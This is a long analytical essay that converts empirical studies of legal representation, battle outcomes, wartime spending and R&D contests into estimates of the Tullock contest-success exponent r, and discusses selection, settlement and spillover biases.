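Most of this effect depended on rent assistance rather than legal argument. For the first part of the trial, a public programme paid tenants' overdue rent, and lawyers helped their clients to get the money. After the programme ended, the effect of a lawyer fell to 8.0 points (standard error 6.9), which is compatible with no effect. Tennessee law gives tenants few defences against a claim for unpaid rent, so lawyers had few ways to help clients without that money. In New York City, where tenants have more legal protection, Cassidy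 and Currie (2022), in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, found that tenants who gained access to free lawyers were less likely to face eviction orders. Their study follows the gradual introduction of a city programme and is not a randomized trial.

| Setting | Side that gets the lawyer | Success without | Success with | Odds multiplied by | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
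| New Jersey pay disputes | Employer | 41% | 71% | 3.5 | No |
| New Jersey pay disputes | Union | 59% | 81% | 3.0 | No |
| Dismissal disputes | Union | 57% | 75% | 2.3 | No |
| Dismissal disputes | Employer | 43% | 54% | 1.6 | No |
| Memphis evictions, whole trial | Tenant | 39% | 62% | 2.5 | Yes |
| Unemployment appeals, offer only | Worker | 72% | 76% | 1.3 | Yes |

In the first four rows the opponent has no lawyer. Success in Memphis means avoiding a judgment for 180 days.

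Vera Institute of Justice's *Universal Legal Representation Program Increases Detained Immigrants' Chances of Securing Relief* (2026) reports the largest effect. It covers more than 3,000 cases in Chicago's immigration court, where a legal aid programme chose clients at random. Its clients were 4.7 times as likely as others to win protection from deportation. The result can't go in the table because the announcement by the institute, which campaigns for free representation, doesn't give the success rate without a lawyer, which is needed to calculate the change in odds. The odds rose about fivefold if that rate was 2%, and more than thirteenfold if it was 15%.

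None of these multiples can be converted into a usable r, because the spending ratio is unknown. A union without a lawyer still prepares its case. If that work is worth $1,000 and a lawyer adds $5,000, tripling the odds implies r = 0.6. If the union's own work is worth only $100, r is less than 0.3, and if it is worth nothing, the ratio is infinite and r is undefined.

### Spending more on a lawyer

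The effect of a bigger legal budget when both sides already have lawyers is more useful to know for most commercial disputes, and for any comparison with other kinds of contest. Two trials in Massachusetts come fairly close to measuring this effect, because tenants in their control groups received some legal help.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) compared an offer of full representation with limited help for tenants in a district court. About two thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with one third of those offered limited help, so the offer multiplied their odds by about four. A sister trial in a housing court, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), found no significant effect. According to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases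 in the United States*, all 184 participants in the housing court trial had attended a clinic on the eviction process or met a staff attorney, and 85 of them then received an offer of full representation.

The district court result would imply r = 0.6 if full representation cost ten times as much as limited help, and about 1.3 if it cost three times as much. The housing court result is compatible with r = 0. Caspi and Rafkin point out that each trial had fewer than 200 participants, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two results.

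The New Jersey disputes allow one rough conversion. Ashenfelter and colleagues cite typical fees of about $5,000 for the union's lawyer and up to $15,000 for the employer's. When both sides hired lawyers, employers could therefore outspend unions by 3 to 1, yet they won only slightly more often than when neither side had a lawyer (45% instead of 41%). If the two sides make equal efforts when neither has a lawyer, the employer's extra spending multiplied its odds by 1.18, and

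r = ln 1.18 / ln 3 ≈ 0.15

The 95% range is wide, from about −0.35 to 0.64, mainly because only 61 disputes had no lawyers. At r = 1, employers with a 3-to-1 lead should have won about 68% of the time, which looks unlikely. But the fee figures are second-hand, and employers may have paid more because their cases were harder or because they paid higher rates for the same work. The converted estimate is therefore weak evidence that doubling or tripling legal fees buys much less than the initial spending.

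Research on lawyers' ability avoids one of these problems. When a court assigns cases to lawyers at random, each lawyer receives a similar mix of strong and weak cases, so lasting differences in their results reflect the lawyers. David Abrams and Albert Yoon used such assignments in 2007 to study criminal defence lawyers. To estimate an exponent on spending from such a study, an analyst would also need to know how much more a better lawyer costs. If the lawyers all earn similar salaries, differences in their skill do not show what a client could achieve with a larger budget.

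### Cases that settle

Even complete records of legal bills and verdicts would give a misleading estimate of r, because the disputes that reach a verdict are not typical. Suppose a plaintiff claims $1 million and a trial would cost each side $100,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to gain $800,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $1 million, so any settlement between those amounts is better for both.

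The two sides in a lawsuit go to trial only if they disagree enough about the plaintiff's chance of winning. Suppose $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $100,000. If the plaintiff puts the chance at 65% and the defendant puts it at 35%, the plaintiff will not accept less than $550,000 and the defendant will not pay more than $450,000, so they cannot settle. In a lopsided case, the same degree of disagreement about the odds might mean estimates of 97% and 90%, a gap too small to justify the cost of a trial. Courts therefore see mostly close cases, and their verdicts make litigation look more uncertain than it is.

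Settlement hides the effect of money on verdicts. If r = 1 and the merits are even, a plaintiff who can outspend the defendant by 9 to 1 has a 90% chance of winning and will probably settle for about $900,000 instead of $500,000, a gain that does not appear in data on verdicts. The plaintiffs with a 9-to-1 spending lead who go to trial mostly have cases weak enough to make the result uncertain. They win about half the time, as do plaintiffs with no spending lead, so a regression of verdicts on spending would give an estimate of r near zero. Bargaining before wars creates a similar problem.

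Selection also begins before any bargaining, when people decide whether to sue. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (Eisenberg and Farber, 1996) studied more than 200,000 federal civil cases using a model in which people are more likely to sue if their litigation costs are low. These costs should vary more among individuals than among corporations, so the model predicts that trial rates and win rates depend on who is suing whom. Plaintiffs with low costs may bring weaker claims and also spend more on them, which would again make money look less effective.

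Randomized trials avoid much of this problem if they follow every case to its end. The unemployment appeals could not be settled. In Memphis, Caspi and Rafkin counted settled and dropped cases as well as judgments, and found that lawyers raised the share of cases settled or dropped by 17 percentage points from 32%. They also surveyed tenants about private deals with landlords and found little sign that lawyers improved them, although only 39% of the tenants they contacted replied. The New Jersey disputes still have this problem, because they reached an arbitrator only after the two sides had failed to agree.

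## War: troop numbers, combat power and victory

Armies leave better records than litigants. For many battles, historians know roughly how many soldiers each side had and who won, which is enough to estimate r directly. Whole wars are harder to study because there are few of them and many disputes end before anyone fights.

### Troop numbers in European battles

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated r from 315 battles in Gaston Bodart's 1908 catalogue. Hwang calls them seventeenth-century battles, although more than a third are from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The armies averaged about 21,000 men and ranged from 1,000 to 260,000.

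The catalogue lists a winner and a loser for each battle. A regression needs both wins and losses, so Hwang chose at random which side's result to record. He also allowed for differences between armies and between wars, which act as advantage weights. His estimate of the exponent on troop numbers was 0.70, with a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% range of 0.47 to 0.94. The estimate rose to 0.80 when he entered every battle twice, once from each side.

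With r = 0.70, an army twice the size of its opponent has a 62% chance of winning, and an army needs about 23 times as many soldiers as its opponent for a 90% chance. The true effect of adding soldiers may be larger. Generals with small armies can often avoid battle, and are more likely to fight when they have good troops or a strong position. So the outnumbered armies in the data were probably better than average in ways that the weights do not capture, which lowers the estimate.

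### A function between the ratio and difference forms

Hwang also used these battles to test whether the ratio or the difference between two armies matters. He derived a function that includes both forms:

ln(odds) = k × (x₁^(1−ρ) − x₂^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0, this is the difference form, in which each extra soldier adds the same amount to the log-odds. As ρ approaches 1, it becomes the Tullock function with r = k, in which each 1% increase in soldiers adds the same amount to the log-odds.

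Suppose one army has 20,000 men and the other has 10,000. If the smaller army gains a few soldiers, the larger one needs 2^ρ times as many to keep its chance of winning unchanged. This multiple is one under the difference form and two under the ratio form. Hwang calls ρ the elasticity of augmentation.

His estimate of ρ was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. That is well within the margin of error of 1, the ratio form's value, but more than five standard errors from 0, the difference form's value. The estimate was 1.00 without the seven battles involving armies of more than 100,000 men, and between 1.13 and 1.28 in three other checks.

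The recorded results also favor the ratio form: they are about 300,000 times as probable under the best-fitting ratio function as under the best-fitting difference function. These battles can distinguish the two forms because they varied enormously in scale. A lead of 1,000 men could decide a battle between armies of 2,000 but hardly matter in one between armies of 50,000.

An estimate of 1.13 would mean that numbers become slightly less decisive as armies grow. It implies an r of 0.78 for two armies of 5,000 men and 0.54 for two armies of 100,000. However, the data are also compatible with no change as armies grow.

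The choice of form affects how to express a commander's value. The Duke of Wellington used to say that Napoleon's presence on the field was worth 40,000 men. Lotzin (2013) set out to test this in *The Emperor on the Battlefield* by fitting both forms to Napoleonic battles. In the difference form, 40,000 extra men improve the odds equally in every battle. In the ratio form with r = 0.70, they would raise Napoleon's chance of winning from 50% to 57% in a battle between armies of 80,000, and to 68% in one between armies of 20,000. Representing his talent as an advantage weight instead would multiply his odds by the same factor in both battles.

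*Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012), the published version of Hwang's study, estimates the elasticity of augmentation from the same two sets of battles, from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. It adds a model of how ρ affects the way a country divides its resources between arms and productive investment, and whether it settles or fights.

### Did war become more decisive?

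Hwang's 2009 study estimates an r of 3.42 (standard error 0.68) for 188 engagements of the Second World War. At that value, a side with twice its opponent's strength has a 91% chance of winning. The gap between 3.42 and 0.70 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

These results do not necessarily show that modern weapons made superior strength far more decisive, although Hwang writes that the large benefit of being slightly stronger appears only in the later data. Calculated consistently, the effect of 10,000 extra soldiers on the chance of winning an even battle is about 61 percentage points for the Second World War and 8 for the earlier battles. Hwang gives an impossible 245 points for the Second World War, apparently because he left out a division by four that he made for the earlier battles.

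The larger problem is that the earlier exponent measures the effect of troop numbers, while the later one measures the effect of "combat power", a calculated score for a force's overall strength. The combat power data come from the retired American colonel Trevor Dupuy and his Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO). They give only the ratio of the two sides' scores, so Hwang could not fit the difference form to them in 2009.

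A better measure of strength gives a higher exponent even if war has not changed, because it leaves fewer unmeasured differences between armies to lower the estimate. Suppose r is 3.42 for combat power, and troop quality varies independently of troop numbers, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A regression on troop numbers alone would then give an r of only about 2.

That accounts for part of the gap, and the way Dupuy built his scores may account for more. According to Lotzin, Dupuy used dozens of variables and fitted curves by hand until they could predict how a battle went. If he adjusted the formula on battles like the ones in the data, his scores partly reflect who won. The exponent would then measure how well the formula fits past battles, and would overestimate what a commander would gain from more combat power.

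The quality of the records is also a concern. A Dupuy Institute researcher who discussed HERO's data on the Italian campaign of 1943–44 did not know who had worked on them or how. Jia and Skaperdas write that many HERO records lack figures for artillery, tanks and supplies.

Comparing 0.70 with 3.42 provides very little evidence that superior numbers have become more decisive. A fair test would use troop numbers in every period. Jia and Skaperdas describe one possible division of the years since 1600 into seven periods, based on changes in military technology. If r rose from one period to the next in such a test, that would be good evidence that superior numbers had become more decisive.

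### Numbers, leadership and morale

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, came closer to such a test. They used a probit regression on battles from 1600 to 1973 to estimate how several factors affected the attacker's chance of success. They concluded that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period, despite changes in weapons. Jia and Skaperdas reproduce the regression results.

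| Factor | Change in attacker's chance (percentage points) | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | +45.3 | Yes |
| Morale | +26.8 | Yes |
| Intelligence | +25.9 | Yes |
| Logistics | +20.2 | Yes |
| Surprise | +14.2 | Yes |
| Force ratio | +5.2 | Yes |
| Posture | −1.5 | No |
| Training | −1.8 | No |
| Technology | −6.2 | No |

The figure for leadership is almost nine times the figure for numbers, but the two aren't directly comparable because their units differ. Each figure is supposed to be the change in probability when a factor goes from 0 to 1. That definition works for surprise, which an attacker either has or lacks, but not for the force ratio, which would be 0 only if the attacker had no troops.

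The result is most naturally read as saying that one extra unit of force ratio, the attacker's strength divided by the defender's, adds 5.2 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. The average ratio was 2.16, so an extra unit means going from 2.16 to 3.16. Multiplying 0.052 by 2.16 gives the effect of a proportional change, about 0.11. This converts to an r of 0.45 if attackers won half their battles and 0.53 if they won 70%. Both values are near Hwang's estimate for European battles and far below the estimate for combat power.

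At r = 0.45, an attacker would need roughly 80 times as many soldiers to match the effect of better leadership. That seems too large to be the effect of leadership alone. Hindsight may explain part of it, since the historians who rated leadership knew who had won.

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, as reported by Jia and Skaperdas, defend the data by arguing that if hindsight had distorted the ratings, nearly all of them would be strongly related to victory, and only a few are. But the pattern in the table is also what we would see if hindsight had distorted only some of the ratings. The largest effects are for leadership and morale, which historians judge largely from how an army fought. Training and technology, which they can judge from facts established before a battle, have no clear effect.

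If the leadership ratings partly reflect the result, an army that won because of its size would also receive a high leadership rating, and the regression would attribute some of the effect of size to leadership. The estimated force-ratio effect would then probably be too low, so the converted exponent of about 0.5 is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Lanchester's laws

Military analysts have another way to relate numbers to results, which describes how two forces destroy each other. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed it during the First World War. In his square law, each soldier can aim at any enemy soldier, so an army's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

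dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here A and B are the numbers of soldiers still fighting in the first and second armies, and a and b measure how quickly one soldier in each army disables enemies. If both armies fight to the end, the first wins when aA² is greater than bB².

If 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally effective ones, the larger army wins with about 1,730 survivors, because it inflicts losses twice as fast and faces less and less fire as the enemy shrinks. The smaller army's soldiers would have to be four times as effective to make the fight even.

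In the linear law, soldiers can't see their targets and fire into an area. An army's losses then also depend on its own size, since a crowded area is easier to hit:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

The larger army now wins with 1,000 survivors, and the smaller one would need to be twice as effective to make the fight even. Hwang's example of a war in which soldiers cannot concentrate their fire is guerrilla warfare, where one side's fighters may be invisible.

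Both laws predict losses and leave out luck, so the side with the advantage always wins. Under the square law, 1,001 soldiers would destroy an equally effective force of 1,000 and have about 45 survivors. As a rule for who wins, the square law is therefore an all-pay auction, where r is infinite, rather than a contest with r = 2.

Hwang points out that this can be misleading, because the equations only approximate a random process. They work well when armies are large and unequal. In the random version, the chance that the next casualty falls on a given side depends on how much fire each side faces, and the army of 1,001 has only about a 51.5% chance of winning.

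Even so, this kind of randomness leaves the exponent r very high. If soldiers are equally effective, r in a nearly even battle is roughly twice the square root of the number of soldiers on each side. That gives about 60 for armies of 1,000 and 280 for armies of 20,000. An army of 1,100 would beat one of 1,000 more than 99.9% of the time.

Hwang's estimate of 0.70 for real battles is hundreds of times lower than 280. The luck of individual shots therefore explains almost none of the uncertainty in a battle, since it averages out over thousands of soldiers. The uncertainty must come mainly from things that affect a whole army at once, such as a surprise attack, a commander's mistake or a panic, which don't average out as armies get larger.

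Analysts have also tested Lanchester's equations against real losses. Hwang cites two studies, by J. H. Engel in 1954 and Robert Samz in 1972, that confirmed the equations with data from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. Lotzin cites a 1962 study by D. Willard for the US Department of Defense, which found that the equations predicted his data poorly. A good fit to one battle shows that the equations can describe how its losses accumulated, but not how often a force of that size would win.

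Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, applied the square law to an entire war by adding a steady flow of reinforcements. If weapons on both sides are equally effective, the winner is the side with the larger value of

initial weapons + monthly reinforcements / θ

where θ is the number of enemy weapons that one weapon destroys in a month. Suppose that θ is 0.1. One navy starts with 200 ships and builds 5 a month, which gives a total of 250. Its enemy starts with 100 ships and builds 20 a month, which gives 300, so the navy that was half the size at the start eventually wins.

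Vandenbroucke fitted the model to the war between Japan and the United States from 1941 to 1945, and it matched fairly well the tonnage of ships each side lost. The model also allows a war to end earlier if one side's casualties become politically unacceptable. But the fit covers only one war, with one winner, so it cannot provide an estimate of r either.

### Money and the outcome of disputes

A war made up of many battles can have a higher exponent than any one of them, as a sports season does compared with a single game. Soldiers are also only one of the things a government can buy. An exponent on military spending for whole wars would therefore be more useful for comparisons with other fields, but simultaneity makes it hard to estimate, because governments spend more when they expect a dangerous war.

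Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025), in *Who Wins Wars?*, avoided much of this problem by using changes in world commodity prices. A rise in the oil price gives an oil exporter more money than its opponent for reasons usually unrelated to their dispute. High oil prices helped pay for Libya's war in Chad in 1980, for example, but prices collapsed in 1986 and Libya lost the next war.

The study covers 742 pairings of opponents in international disputes from 1977 to 2013. It scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. When price changes gave a country a gain worth 10% of its GDP relative to its opponent, its expected score rose by 0.032. Federle and colleagues describe this as a 3.2-percentage-point higher chance of winning instead of drawing. The estimate comes from comparing disputes between the same two countries at different times, and it hardly changes when they exclude goods for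 which the two countries have a large share of world trade.

Only about a tenth of the extra money went to the military. If money helps only through military spending, extra military spending worth 10% of GDP would have ten times the effect, or 32 points.

These figures imply an r of roughly 0.35, if a draw counts as half a win. Countries in conflict spent about 5% of GDP on their military, so an extra 1% of GDP is a 20% increase in spending. That increase raises the expected score by 0.032, which moves the chance of success in an even dispute from 50% to 51.6%.

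The exponent r is higher if draws are excluded. If three quarters of disputes ended in draws and the rest were split evenly between wins and losses, the same effect would raise the chance of winning from 12.5% to 14.1% and lower the chance of losing from 12.5% to 10.9%, which implies an r of about 1.4.

Both figures depend on the assumption that windfalls affect outcomes only through military spending. If a richer country also fights better because it can keep its population fed or pay its debts, the estimated exponent on military spending is too high. Federle and colleagues found that windfalls did reduce foreign debt. Only 1.4% of the disputes were full wars, with at least 1,000 combat deaths, so the result mostly concerns threats, shows of force and smaller clashes.

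Some of the strongest predictors of victory are results of earlier fighting. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) examined conventional wars from 1932 to 2003 and found that air superiority predicted the winner better than other well-known factors. But a side usually has to win control of the air during the war, so air superiority is more a measure of performance than an input, like runs in baseball.

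### Coalitions

Many wars have several countries on one or both sides, and adding up their resources can be misleading. Kenkel and Ramsay (2016), in *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, modelled disputes in which each country chooses how much effort to make. A side's chance of winning is its share of total effort, with each country's effort weighted by its military effectiveness. This is a Tullock function in which r, the decisiveness of effort, is fixed at 1 rather than estimated.

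In this model, each extra unit of effort is equally burdensome to a country, so two identical allies together make only as much effort as one would alone. Adding the second ally doubles the coalition's population but leaves its total effort and its chance of winning unchanged. An analyst who measured the coalition's strength by its population would therefore estimate too low a value of r.

The later version of this work, *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), similarly concludes that free riding makes a coalition's power differ from the sum of its members' power. In its estimates, a country's population and economy influence its military effectiveness most, and its type of government matters less. In the 2016 version, economic and political characteristics had no discernible effect, so the estimates appear sensitive to the details of the model.

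### When states concede without fighting

Wars, like trials, are an unusual sample of disputes, because a state that expects to lose can often do better by making concessions than by fighting. James Fearon, whose work Hwang summarises, gave two main reasons why leaders may still fail to agree. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its promises.

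The bargaining part of Kenkel and Ramsay's model shows how the first reason can lead to war. One state demands part of a prize, and the other either accepts or fights. Suppose the prize is a territory worth $100 million and war would cost the first state $5 million. The first state doesn't know its opponent's cost, which follows an exponential distribution with an average of $10 million. Ignoring the cost of effort during the war, the first state's best demand is $5 million more than its chance of winning times $100 million.

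The first state demands $55 million if the two states are equally strong and $85 million if it has an 80% chance of winning. In both cases the opponent fights only if war would cost it less than $5 million, which happens 39% of the time. Greater strength gets the first state a better deal but does not change the chance of war.

A data set of wars alone would omit these better deals. The opponents who choose to fight are also unusually willing to endure losses, and if they therefore fight harder, the stronger side will win less often than we would expect from its resources.

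Counting concessions as defeats creates the opposite problem. Suppose r is 1 and one side has four times its opponent's resources in each of 100 disputes. If all of them led to war, the stronger side would win 80. But the weaker side concedes 90 of them. It fights the other 10, where a hidden advantage makes the contest even, and wins five. Counting the concessions as defeats therefore gives the stronger side 95 wins.

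If an analyst counted only the wars, each side would have won half of them and the estimate of r would be 0. Including the concessions would raise the stronger side's record to 95 wins out of 100 and the estimate to about 2.1. Federle and colleagues include concessions in their main analysis, but their conclusion holds when they count only military victories.

*Modeling "Effectiveness" in International Relations* gives another reason to separate wars from smaller disputes. It infers each country's ability from whom it beat, and finds that the side that moved first had little advantage in wars but a substantial one in smaller disputes, possibly because states often start small disputes against opponents they expect to back down.

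Military spending can also affect which disputes occur. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, found that higher spending reduces conflict between pairs of countries, although even large increases reduce it only modestly. If spending prevents the disputes that a country would have won most easily, those that still occur will make its spending look less effective than it is.

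Researchers can instead look for the effects of military strength in agreements between states. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Power* (Cooley 2020) assumes that governments lower trade barriers partly to avoid attack by stronger countries. The model's parameter γ measures how much military superiority reduces the cost of attacking. Using data on military spending in 2011, Cooley estimates that the threat of force raised the value of world trade by 63%.

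Although γ is an exponent on the ratio of two countries' military spending, it cannot be compared with r, because it determines how expensive a war would be for the attacker and the model has no separate probability of defeat. The simpler evidence behind γ comes from 56 pairings of countries. Governments that spent more on their militaries relative to a partner got somewhat better trade terms from that partner, but the estimate became too imprecise to be informative once Cooley allowed the effect to vary with distance.

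## R&D: research spending, patents and prize competitions

Several companies can succeed at the same research project, or all of them can fail. Companies also learn from each other's work, and one that loses a race may still profit from what it developed. This makes it hard to say who won a research contest, and harder to say how much spending helped. The evidence comes from patent counts, US Navy contracts and online prize competitions. Every exponent below is either a converted estimate or follows from a model's assumptions.

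### From patent counts to an exponent

Fonseca gives R&D competition as a natural example of a Tullock contest, since each dollar makes a company more likely to achieve the breakthrough that leads to a patent. Suppose that each company's discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate that depends on its spending:

λᵢ = c × xᵢʳ

Here λᵢ is the average number of discoveries that company i makes in a year, xᵢ is its research spending, and c is the same for every company. If two companies compete and the first discovery wins the whole prize, company 1's chance of winning is

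p₁ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

This is the Tullock function, and its exponent, r, is also the output elasticity of research, the percentage change in discoveries for each 1% change in spending. If r is 0.5, a company that doubles its spending makes 41% more discoveries, and its chance of beating an otherwise equal rival to the next one rises from 50% to 58.6%. An economist could therefore estimate r without observing any races, by measuring how discoveries increase with spending.

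The race may also end without a winner. Suppose an outside event, such as a cancelled budget, can end it at a random time before either company succeeds. Both companies are then less likely to win, but the ratio of their chances is still λ₁/λ₂.

Patents are the usual measure of discoveries. *Econometric Models for Count Data with an Application to the Patents-R&D Relationship* (Hausman, Hall and Griliches, 1984) developed statistical methods for relating patent counts to R&D. Companies that did more R&D for their size also tended to have a higher underlying propensity to patent, but most of this correlation disappeared after controlling for each company's book value and whether it belonged to a scientific industry. The propensity to patent acts as an advantage weight, so a simple comparison of companies would credit research spending with patents that reflect size and industry, making the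 estimate of r too high.

Hausman and colleagues also found that companies were getting fewer patents from their more recent R&D. If research had become 20% less productive for everyone, races would take longer but the odds would not change, because each company's rate of discovery would fall by the same proportion. The odds become less sensitive to spending only if the elasticity falls. The decline in their data depended on the amount of R&D, which suggests that the elasticity did fall.

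Fitting their data required two further sources of random variation, one between companies and one between years for the same company. This variation makes the winner of a race harder to predict from spending. If unpredictable factors commonly double or halve each company's rate of discovery, the exponent for an even race is about a sixth lower than the elasticity.

Patents also differ greatly in importance. A company can double its patent count by protecting minor improvements without becoming more likely to make the discovery its rivals are also pursuing. The elasticity of patent counts is therefore a poor substitute for r when the prize is a single major breakthrough.

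### When the next discovery does not decide the race

Many technologies need several breakthroughs. Suppose the prize goes to the first company to make four discoveries, and each company works at a constant rate. Company 1 then always has the same chance, p₁, of making the next discovery, so the race works exactly like a best-of-seven series in sport. The exponent for the whole contest is about 2.2 times the exponent for one discovery. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company that spends twice as much as its rival wins 68% of the time, compared with 59% if a single discovery decided the race.

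A company's odds also depend on its past research. Suppose the odds are proportional to each company's stock of knowledge, 15% of which becomes obsolete each year, and two companies have always spent the same amount. This year's spending is then only 15% of each company's stock. If one company doubles its spending for one year, its odds rise to 1.15 to 1, which implies an exponent of 0.2. If it spends twice as much as its rival for five years, its stock grows by 56% and the exponent is 0.64. The exponent approaches 1 only after about two decades. A study that relates patents to the same year's R&D can therefore greatly understate the effect of a sustained lead in spending.

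Spillovers have the opposite effect. A patent publishes the invention it protects, researchers change employers, and a rival can often take a product apart to see how it works. Suppose a dollar of a rival's research is half as useful to a company as a dollar of its own, and discoveries are proportional to useful research. If the companies spend $2 million and $1 million, they have $2.5 million and $2 million of useful research. The bigger spender's chance of winning is 55.6%, compared with 66.7% without spillovers.

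For companies that spend similar amounts, a simple rule connects the output elasticity to the exponent for winning:

exponent for winning ≈ output elasticity × (1 − s)

In the example, a company that raises its spending by 1% makes 0.67% more discoveries but improves its odds by only 0.33%, because its rival also benefits from that spending. The rule requires an elasticity estimated with the rival's spending held constant. If all companies raise their spending together, perhaps because the field has become more promising, each makes 1% more discoveries for every 1% increase. An analyst who ignored the rivals' spending would then estimate an exponent three times the correct value.

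Neither measure of r makes sense if one company's result doesn't affect another's. Several companies developed successful COVID-19 vaccines, for instance. When each company's chance of success depends only on its own budget, extra spending raises that chance without reducing anyone else's. Spending more than a rival is then useful only if being early or having a better product brings in more customers.

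### Research contracts for the US Navy

Government procurement provides unusually complete records of research contests. Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, modelled a US Department of Defense programme that pays small businesses to develop products such as a compact power system for amphibious vehicles. He used contracts from the Navy, which runs each contest in three phases:

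1. In Phase I, usually two or three companies receive about $80,000 each to find out whether their ideas are feasible.
2. In Phase II, about 40% of these companies receive a much larger contract to build and test prototypes, typically over two years.
3. In Phase III, the Navy buys the finished product from at most one company.

Bhattacharya (2020), in *Understanding the Incentives for Small Businesses to Participate in the Acquisition Process*, reports that Phase II contracts averaged about $803,000 and Phase III contracts $8.77 million. Of 2,875 contests from 2000 to 2012, 17% ended without any company reaching Phase II, and about 9% led to a Phase III contract. Three quarters of the contests that reached Phase II had one company left, so the main risk for most companies at that stage was that their own project would fail.

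In the model, Phase I spending raises the chance of finding a workable idea, and luck determines how much the idea is worth to the Navy. Phase II spending makes a low delivery cost more likely, but luck also affects this cost. A project succeeds if it would cost less to deliver than it is worth. If more than one project succeeds, the Navy chooses the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most.

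The Phase I data can't show how much money matters, because nearly every company received the same amount. The model assumes that the chance of success rises with the square root of spending. Phase II contracts ranged from about $200,000 to $2 million, so they are more informative.

An earlier version of the study, Bhattacharya (2018), *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, found that Phase II effort had little effect compared with luck. Doubling effort would lower delivery costs by about 10%. The luckiest 1% of outcomes had delivery costs of $4.1 million or less, while the luckiest 10% included costs of up to $24.8 million. To cut its costs from $24.8 million to $4.1 million through effort alone, a company would have to spend more than 80,000 times as much. The projects were worth $14 million to $18 million on average and varied little in value within a contest, so success depended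 mainly on luck in the delivery cost.

These results allow a conversion. The chance that a project would cost less than it was worth averaged 6.7%, and it rose by 1.2 percentage points for each unit of log effort. Therefore

r = 0.012 / (0.067 × 0.933) ≈ 0.19

Doubling effort raises the chance of success from 6.7% to about 7.5%. The standard error of the effort effect gives a 95% range of about 0.03 to 0.35 for the exponent r. This exponent describes the odds of success against failure, but the exponent for beating a rival is almost the same because two companies in one contest rarely both succeed.

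Simpler comparisons give much higher figures. In the 2018 regressions, 10% more Phase II funding was associated with about a 1.5 percentage point higher chance of reaching Phase III, where the average chance was 10.5%. The 2020 study compared companies within the same contest. The company with the least funding won a Phase III contract less than 5% of the time. A company with twice as much funding won one more than 10% of the time, and a company with two and a half times as much won one more than 20% of the time.

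| Evidence from Phase II | What it compares | Converted r |
|---|---|---|
| Structural model, 2018 | The same project with more or less effort | 0.19 |
| Regression, 2018 | Contests with more or less funding on similar topics | 1.7 |
| Comparison within contests, 2020 | Companies with more or less funding in the same contest | At least 1.0 at double the funding, 1.5 at two and a half times |

The comparison within contests removes differences in how difficult the topics were, but its estimate is too noisy to rule out no effect. Both higher estimates suffer from simultaneity, since spending can affect success, but Navy guidelines also allow more funding for projects that look more likely to lead to a product. The structural model is meant to separate these two effects by assuming that companies with more valuable projects spend more. It then uses the largest Phase III contract at each level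 of Phase II spending to infer the projects' value.

The structural model assumes that each Phase II contract equals the amount a company would choose to spend if every extra dollar were its own, but the 2018 estimates do not fit this assumption well. A 1% increase in the average contract costs about $8,000 and lowers delivery costs by 0.16%. That saves about $15,000 on a typical successful project, but only 6.7% of projects succeed, so the expected saving is about $1,000. Projects that the increase makes just worth delivering add almost nothing, because their costs nearly equal their value. Since the winner keeps only about 63% of the gain, a company spending its own money would have spent much less.

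The last $8,000 would be worth spending only if effort were about 13 times as effective, which implies an r of about 2.4. That is even higher than the regression estimate, which is probably already too high. More likely, companies accept larger contracts than they would fund themselves because the Navy is paying. The 0.19 figure is therefore more uncertain than its standard error suggests.

The published study revised the estimates. According to Bhattacharya's summary in Microeconomic Insights, companies keep about half of the surplus they generate, and the outcome of Phase II is much more uncertain than that of Phase I. The 2018 exponent is best read as a low estimate of the effect of Phase II money, and the simple comparisons as high estimates. The exponent seems more likely to be below 1 than above it, because the Navy's preference for promising projects inflates all the higher figures.

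### One large project or several small ones

Money can have a large effect on a whole research effort even when the exponent for a single project is low. Under the 2018 estimates, doubling one company's Phase II effort raises its chance of success from 6.7% to 7.5%. Giving the same additional money to a second company raises the chance that at least one succeeds to about 13%, if their results are independent. The regressions are consistent with a large benefit from adding companies, since each additional Phase II company was associated with a 7.6-percentage-point increase in the chance of reaching Phase III.

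The same reasoning applies within a company. If a company can start as many independent, fixed-size projects as it can afford, its exponent on total spending is 1, as in Baye and Hoppe's case of independent research trials. That holds even if spending more on each project would give an exponent of only 0.19.

Real projects are rarely fully independent. Two teams may rely on the same mistaken theory, or the product may be physically impossible, in which case a second team does not help. Good researchers may also be scarce, so the second team is weaker than the first. In these cases, the exponent on total spending falls below 1, although it may still be much higher than the exponent for a single project.

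More rivals can also reduce effort, because each has less chance of winning. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, in *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, found that extra competitors in software contests on the website Topcoder often weakened the incentive to work but broadened the search for solutions. The balance between these effects depended on the type of problem.

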